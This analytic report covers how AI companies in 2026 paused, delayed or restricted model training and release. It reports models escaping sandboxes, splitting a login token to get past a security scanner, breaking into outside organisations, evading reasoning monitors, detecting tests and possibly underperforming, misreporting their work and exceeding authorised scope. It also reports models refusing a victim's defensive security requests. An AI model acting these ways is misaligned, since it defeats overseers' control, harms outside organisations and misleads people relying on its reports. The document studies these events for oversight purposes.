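A leader who cannot stop rivals can still promise to stop under certain conditions. Such a promise might reassure them enough to make the same one. Whether it does depends on what the conditions are and whether anyone outside the company could tell that they had been met.

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2015 plan to require consent before release | Technology that might endanger humanity | OpenAI's board |
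| OpenAI's 2018 charter | A trustworthy rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI, case by case |
| A pledge to slow down if others do | Restraint by rivals | Each company |
| Anthropic's 2026 statement that it would stop | A belief that people cannot build AI safely | Anthropic |

The 2015 plan appears in emails that OpenAI itself published. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The plan gave the decision to identifiable people, but it covered only releases, not internal tests like the one the Hugging Face agents escaped from.

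OpenAI's charter went further. Altman sent Musk a draft in April 2018, a week before he planned to publish it. The draft warned of a race in the late stages of AGI development, without time for precautions. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In a draft announcement the following year, OpenAI said it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

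The clause would be hard to invoke. Someone has to estimate the rival's chance of success, and when several companies are only months apart, it may never be clear whether a rival has come close "before we do". OpenAI also has to trust the rival. A leader who stays in the race because he thinks the others are less careful will never find a rival he trusts enough to stop for, so he will never have to keep the promise. The same draft says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" to have any effect on AGI's impact on society, which gives its leaders another reason not to drop out.

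A company risks less by pledging to slow down if others do, because it gives up nothing unless its rivals hold back too. But if two leaders each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without either ever stopping. To avoid this, they need an agreed date to stop and a way to check that the other has done so. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case in which a group escaped the unilateralist's curse by agreement. However, the biologists gave up some months of research, while an AI company that paused could lose its lead in a market worth trillions.

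Companies have also published more specific promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these precautions". Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says these commitments are often "relatively vague" and that companies explicitly mark them as early or exploratory. Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board, defends this as the fastest way to learn, since a company can try a rule, notice its faults and improve it. That is a good reason for a company to keep its rules flexible, but a promise it can revise gives little reassurance to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

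Amodei's promise is the broadest and the hardest to test. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the sentence alongside critics who want a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The promise makes sense within his argument, because the world would gain nothing from having a careful company in front if no amount of care could make AI safe.

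But he names no evidence that would change his mind, and such evidence is hard to imagine because he believes the danger depends on developers' choices. He could explain each new incident as a bad choice that a better company would have avoided. A more useful promise would name a result in advance. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop if its models could still evade its monitors after a year of work on the problem.

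### Not knowing how careful the others are

In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example was the pause in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman had an interest in saying this, since they were asking for standards that would bind their rivals too. But the problem is real, because a leader who doesn't know his rivals' standards can't tell whether those standards are worse than his own, whether the rivals are keeping a joint promise, or whether they had good reasons for going ahead when he stopped.

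A leader can learn something about how careful rival companies are from what they publish, which includes descriptions of their safety tests and reports of some incidents. But the companies write these accounts themselves and can disclose only what they have noticed. Without better information, he has to guess, and if he guesses that his rivals are careless, he has an excuse to stay in the race.

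OpenAI responded by publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Rivals can use them to judge how capable the models are, but not how carefully OpenAI tests or guards them, which is what OpenAI says it cannot see at other companies. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams may take more risks when they learn only about each other's capabilities.

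Embedded evaluators could do more about this. Amodei wants them to report incidents, assess both the finished models and how companies train them, and verify that companies follow their safety practices and keep their commitments. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. An evaluator could see the test results and staff warnings that reached Amodei, but could not tell whether he had privately stopped believing in safe AI. One organisation working inside several companies could also say whether their precautions were broadly comparable without revealing how any of them builds its models. The companies would have to let it publish unwelcome findings, however, and the least careful company would have the most reason to refuse it access.

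## Training halted or delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of its training in 2026 without waiting for the other to agree. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the two companies, which sometimes disclosed a halt only after work had resumed.

| Case | What set it off | What stopped | What went on | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
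| OpenAI: long-running model | The model got round its sandbox and a security scanner | Staff's use of the model | Work with other models | Length not disclosed; limited access returned several weeks before July 20 | A new monitor did better on replays of the failures |
| OpenAI: models due for release | The Hugging Face incident | RL training | Products and most other research | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
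| OpenAI: largest RL run | The same incident and early evidence about Astra | The run | Smaller runs | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: Astra | Evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | From August 7, work that missed new security requirements | Work that met them | Many tasks still waiting on August 18 | Each task moved to a more secure environment |
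| OpenAI: most capable models | A model reached the internet on September 20 | Training, evaluation and internal use | Work on less capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | Break-out tests, repairs and no internet access |
| Anthropic: hacking tests | Three break-ins by Claude | Outside tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Most RL training | No end date in the August 31 announcement | New controls, including live monitoring |
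| Anthropic: higher-risk RL | The same break-ins | Some training environments | Other RL training | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | A new monitor or a manual review |
| Anthropic: next frontier model | Precaution | Start of pre-training | Smaller projects and product launches | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Any new model that advances the frontier | Its use in making later models more capable | Its use in safety research | 14 days per model | None beyond the wait |

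### A model withdrawn from internal use

The earliest case involved a model that could work on its own for very long periods, the one that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using the model, they told it to post the results of one task only to Slack. The task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token in its code. The model split the token in two and rejoined it later, writing in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

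OpenAI withdrew the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. Before restoring access, staff replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason.

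OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it learned that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The monitoring it had added after the first halt did not stop them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools.

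### OpenAI's summer halts

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. RL training on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer.

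OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down with Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. By August 7, early tests suggested that Astra might be able to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the White House it would delay the release. Forkast reports that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, said later that month that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

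Little changed for customers, though. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work and most research continued. OpenAI had a reason to treat products differently, since its later tests suggested that the products' safeguards would have prevented the July attack.

One of the new rules addresses what went wrong in June, when on-call staff saw a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now aims to alert its safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the monitor indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, and those staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's account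 staff still have to carry it out. When nobody is sure whether the danger is real, staff no longer need to convince anyone that it is before they stop a run.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had called the run "planned" in August, but *Path to Astra* describes it as "paused", so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. If the hold started when OpenAI learned of its part in the attack, it lasted 39 days.

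OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The one figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Unlike a halt, which takes some weeks once, this expense will continue for as long as the monitoring does, and a rival that monitors less will avoid it.

### Eleven days in September

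On September 20, about three weeks after the large run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use resumed on October 1. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but this looks like a misprint, because an 11-day pause ending on October 1 would have started on September 20.

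Judging by the dates, OpenAI halted the work on the day of the escape. In July, its agents had been organising for more than a week before staff began stopping the test runs.

Before this restart, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. These weaknesses let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and barred internet access for frontier training. Before the July restart, staff had fixed only the weakness they already knew about. Looking for unknown weaknesses is a better basis for restarting, though it cannot show that none are left.

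OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

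OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. In the meantime, a rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have kept waiting after OpenAI had resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, had told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and the delayed announcement illustrates that need.

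If the July and September halts covered the same work, OpenAI's most advanced RL training was halted for 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1. That would be a substantial interruption for a company in a close race, even though neither halt seems long by itself.

### Anthropic's halts after its own incidents

When Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations, it stopped outside groups from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused training for several weeks in higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this on September 1, the day after Anthropic disclosed it.

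Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own RL pause was probably still under way or only just over at the time. The company may have been talking about different models or a different kind of behaviour, but a rival who relied on its statement would have thought that only OpenAI was slowing down.

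If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid being caught. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company therefore modified its new monitor to avoid rewarding evasion before restarting the paused environments. By August 31 most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the monitor.

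It is less clear when the outside tests resumed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* notes that Anthropic gave no date for lifting the pause, while Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports in its headline that they had restarted. Stopping tests prevents another accident during a test, but if the model keeps training in the meantime, its developers know less about what it can do. Anthropic kept most of its RL training going.

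*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong commentary, judges the RL pause to be the more expensive of Anthropic's two pauses but probably smaller than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, though Anthropic has not said how much of its training used the paused environments.

Anthropic also began to take its incidents more seriously. In July it had mostly blamed the test set-up, but it later wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it added a test in which a hacking task has no permitted solution. OpenAI built a similar test from its hardest hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of failure, but each company designed its test around the last incident, and the next incident may be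 different.

### A delay without an incident

Nolan quotes Roon, a popular commentator, who welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic would delay its next pre-training run appears to be an attempt at such a pause. He called the delay a precaution and said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it.

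Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and, Mathur reports, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while still testing it, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

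A leader can order a halt after an incident simply because a current model has misbehaved. Delaying a model that nobody has trained yet makes sense only if he expects it to be more dangerous than his safeguards can handle, so the November delay is better evidence that fear of the next model affected a decision. However, Amodei took this precaution after four months of incidents at several companies.

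Fear of losing control was not the only motive for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October 26 filing for investors. Anthropic said there that it wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. By November 30 Amodei was also citing alignment. Preventing theft does make the world safer if a thief would use the model recklessly, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so a leader who did not fear his own systems at all could want it.

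The two kinds of stop also end differently. After an incident, staff can at least name the fault they have to repair. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he sets no public criteria for that judgment. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. The investor filing is some evidence that Anthropic did change its schedule, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was.

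A planned delay probably loses a company less work per week than a sudden halt. Anthropic could reassign staff in advance and use its computers for something else, while OpenAI had to stop work that was already running. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

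Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait is meant to give researchers time to examine each new frontier model before the company uses it to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

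This wait sets Anthropic back by less than two weeks, because the previous model can keep helping with research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model makes research 10% faster. Anthropic would then lose about a day and a half of work at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and nine days of work by waiting 90 days, which Amodei wants as the upper end of a legal requirement. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would lose a full two weeks of work at the old pace. The rule therefore delays research very little when models improve slowly, but much more when recursive self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei thinks people most need the time.

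Two weeks may not be long enough to notice a problem. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in, and OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model only by letting staff use it. The wait also doesn't protect against an escape. A new model can still run as an agent on safety research during that time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing research into better models. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, although an embedded evaluator could check those decisions.

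### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models during these pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's September halt and ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Google released several Gemini 4 models that autumn, including Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, when Anthropic was delaying its own pre-training. Anthropic still released products too, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

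These launches don't show that anyone exploited a rival's pause. Companies prepare releases months ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of their pauses only afterwards. In the race models, a leader sees a rival stop and then decides what to do, but in 2026 leaders often learned of a pause too late to respond.

There is also no good public data on customers leaving OpenAI or Anthropic because of a halt. A large shift would be surprising, since both companies kept selling their existing products. Customers would notice a halt only if a later model arrived late or was worse than a competitor's, and even then it would be hard to attribute the difference to a few lost weeks of training.

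No comparable halt of training has been reported at Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI unit or any Chinese developer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Google and Meta. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Either company may have paused work without announcing it. If neither did, an incident alone was not enough to make a company stop, and the attitudes of its leaders and staff probably mattered too.

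### The work that stopped and the work that didn't

Most of the halts applied to RL training, hacking tests and internal use, in which a model takes actions and can therefore escape. No company has said it interrupted a pre-training run, though Anthropic postponed the start of one. OpenAI said its September halt covered "training", but when it announced the restart, it mentioned RL training and internal use.

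This is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, because a model in pre-training mostly learns from data and has few chances to attack anyone. It does less to address the rapid growth in capabilities that worries Amodei and Pachocki. Better containment of today's agents makes it safer to keep training stronger ones. Only two of the year's measures, the November delay and, to a small extent, the 14-day wait, were meant to slow that growth.

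None of the disclosed halts lasted as long as the "few months" that Amodei says often separate the leading American companies. The longest with known dates were Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI's hold on its largest run, which lasted up to 39 days. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. But Google was back at the top of the rankings by November, so Anthropic may have had little or no lead over Google when it put off its next model, and the delay may have been longer than that lead.

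## Releasing, restricting or withholding a model under doubt

Once a company has trained a model, its leaders decide who may use it, often before they know how dangerous it is. In 2026 they often restricted a model's release rather than opening it to everyone or withholding it entirely. Whether a restricted release makes people safer depends largely on whether the danger comes from the customers or from the model itself.

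### Between full release and none

| Choice | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Release with some abilities blocked | Customers using those abilities to do harm | Customers who get round the block, and a model that oversteps in ordinary work |
| Access for selected customers | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved customers, and a model that misbehaves while working for them |
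| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Misbehaviour in tests and research, theft, and misuse by staff |
| Release of a weaker sibling | Harm that only the stronger model could do | The sibling's own faults, and the stronger model if staff still use it |

Giving fewer customers access to a model puts fewer agents to work, so there are fewer chances for one to escape. But it does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company, where an hour of work may be much riskier than an hour for a customer. If customers account for 90% of a model's working hours and staff for 10%, and every hour is equally risky, keeping the model from customers removes 90% of the danger of an escape. If an internal hour is 20 times as risky, it removes only 31%.

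Blocking a model's abilities also hurts people who need them for defence. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models while dealing with the July attack, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025

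An earlier case, the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, involved a fear of misuse. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned launch, Amodei learned on Slack that senior safety staff were worried the model could help people create biological weapons without the right safeguards. Anthropic was then close to completing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

According to Bloomberg Businessweek's 2025 profile of Amodei, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They took almost a week and found that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released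 it slightly late. If it had been as capable as they feared, Anthropic's rules would have required stronger safeguards and, until those were ready, interim measures such as weakening the model, blocking some of its answers or not releasing it.

Amodei called the delay "painful", but it was short, and much of the account comes from him. It is reasonable evidence that he would postpone a launch for better testing, but only weak evidence that he would delay one by months.

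The staff were asking what the model could do when asked, and a week of tests could largely answer that. Testing whether a model will do something nobody asked for is harder, especially if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

### GPT-6 Astra, from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

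On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company restricted Astra without waiting for proof. It paused some internal work, tightened security and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

Altman wrote later in August that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but a model's abilities can outgrow a company's safeguards even if the model behaves well. Two weeks later, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

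By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

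OpenAI could still release Astra under the Critical rating, but it needed stronger safeguards during development and before launch. On the same day, it announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI had brought in outside testers, but it made the final judgement itself on how dangerous its product was and whether its safeguards were good enough.

Those precautions covered misuse and loss of control separately. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced hacking requests. The widely available version will review code for security flaws but won't write a sample attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the more advanced abilities.

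In OpenAI's tests of ways to get around its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At those rates, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 36% chance of getting at least one past Astra and a 93% chance with Sol. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other software to catch misuse, but they suggest that refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker.

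OpenAI's first safeguards against loss of control covered use inside the company. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required alignment tests before internal use. OpenAI then restricted deployment of Astra models for a period before staff could use them more widely as coding agents. For customers, OpenAI added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the system may ask the user to review a suspicious action, while for developers who build Astra into their own software, the task stops. Asking users is the weaker protection, since they may not understand what the agent is doing and may just want it to finish.

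OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities first. But paying ChatGPT customers were due to get Astra "in the coming days", leaving very little time to repair software. After that, protection against misuse depended mainly on the model's refusals and OpenAI's checks on users.

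Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch, moments after OpenAI had warned that its models were getting harder to understand and monitor. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company also said that other AI models had, for the first time, played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Using AI models as supervisors makes sense if people can no longer check everything themselves, but the supervision is then only as reliable as those models.

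OpenAI's concerns about control affected the date and conditions of Astra's release. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August, but still launched it within a month of the company's first warning. Cyprus Mail comments that the concerns were not enough to delay Astra's immediate release, which is true of the launch day but leaves out the August delays. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

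### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model had failed to meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

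*OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that the new model did improve on what Jain called "model laziness". This improvement may be related to the safety failures. An agent that gives up less easily gets more work done, but it may also keep going when it reaches a limit that someone set on purpose, as OpenAI's long-running model had done with its sandbox earlier in the year.

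Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of concern about control than the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's customers. The model could overstep without anyone misusing it, so refusing dangerous requests or vetting customers would not have solved the problem. However, customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A leader with no fear of catastrophe could have shelved the model to protect the product's reputation, particularly after a summer of hacking incidents.

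OpenAI shelved the model but planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with RL. That may well be the best way to correct the faults, but it meant safety depended on OpenAI's internal controls. An agent in a research cluster had got past those controls eight days before the announcement.

OpenAI then released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, so the company still had something new to sell while it held back the stronger model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives these results from OpenAI's safety tests:

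| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a safety stress test while using a computer | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-6.1 Sol behaved much better than the model it replaced, but a little worse than the larger GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. A less capable model is therefore not always better behaved. Releasing it can still be safer, because it can do less damage when it oversteps, but that argument weakens as its abilities approach those of the larger model. Bad behaviour is probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests.

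### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card at length and comments on it.

On most alignment tests, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI had corrected much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a comparison with the older, released model does not establish how much. One fault may also partly remain. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in part because its reporting was inaccurate, and both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

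In other respects the new model was harder to trust than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to trick into helping with harmful requests, so it adjusted their refusals.

OpenAI relied partly on tighter safeguards around the model. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of internal training and tests, and planned to offer the version with fewer hacking refusals only to a smaller group of customers it had approved separately. Restricting access reduces misuse, while the monitoring and containment are meant to catch a model acting on its own. Mowshowitz grants that the extra monitoring and alignment checks "are not nothing" but doubts they would be enough if it mattered most. He also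 thinks similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models improve. He may be too pessimistic about the safeguards, but equal scores are less reassuring for a model that more often detects that it is being tested.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the level below Critical, while GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of High. The company rated both models Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical dangers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. OpenAI based the self-improvement rating on several tests of research skill. In one, the model had to work out from code and logs why real OpenAI experiments had failed. In another, it had to make a small language model train faster, and Mowshowitz describes its improvement on that test as a huge jump.

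OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. Most of the dangers OpenAI describes arise inside the company. A model that helps with research could alter test results, supply bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. If no one noticed, later models could be less safe. A research agent might also get hold of passwords or a model's weights. Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra from customers would have done almost nothing about these dangers as long as OpenAI's researchers used it, though it would have kept other companies from using it to speed up their own AI research.

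Testing had also become less conclusive since Anthropic's week in 2025. OpenAI's high-level biology tests gave GPT-6.2 Astra slightly lower scores than its predecessor, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model detected it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. The discrepancy may also have a more ordinary explanation, such as differences between the tests. But if he is right, more testing of the same kind would not have removed the doubt.

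Meanwhile, OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Another delay would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position at a time when the evidence about safety was mixed, though this doesn't show that competition made OpenAI release the model too early.

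### Mythos, Argon and Muse

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos before OpenAI limited Astra, and Semafor compares the two launches. Restricting the release of a model that is very good at hacking mainly addresses misuse, and could not have prevented Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious software package during one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later limited its staff's use of a model while still testing it, which was a better response to that kind of danger.

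Amodei draws the same distinction between misuse and loss of control in his November essay. He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". The last condition covers use by a company's own researchers as much as by its customers.

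Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, and Meta delayed its Muse model. Fear of misuse or fear of losing control could lead to either decision. A company might limit access to keep a model from criminals, or to see how it behaves with a few customers before releasing it more widely. Muse's own hacking incident gave Meta a reason to worry about control. But Zuckerberg's public argument was about liability, and a company may be liable for harm whether a customer or the model itself causes it. He could therefore have delayed Muse without sharing Amodei's fear that the next generation of models may be uncontrollable.

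## Company rules, boards, staff and investors

Zuckerberg could delay Muse on his own because he controls most of the votes at Meta. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, where this year's share listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If either man thinks a model is safe, his board can do little to stop him. OpenAI and Anthropic work differently because their founders worried that pursuing profit would push them into taking risks. The founders wrote rules for themselves and set up unusual boards.

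### Safety frameworks and what rivals do

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. A rule like this helps a worried employee, who can point out that a model has reached a limit set in the policy without convincing the chief executive that a catastrophe is likely. It also helps a worried chief executive, who can tell investors that the company is following a policy they already knew about.

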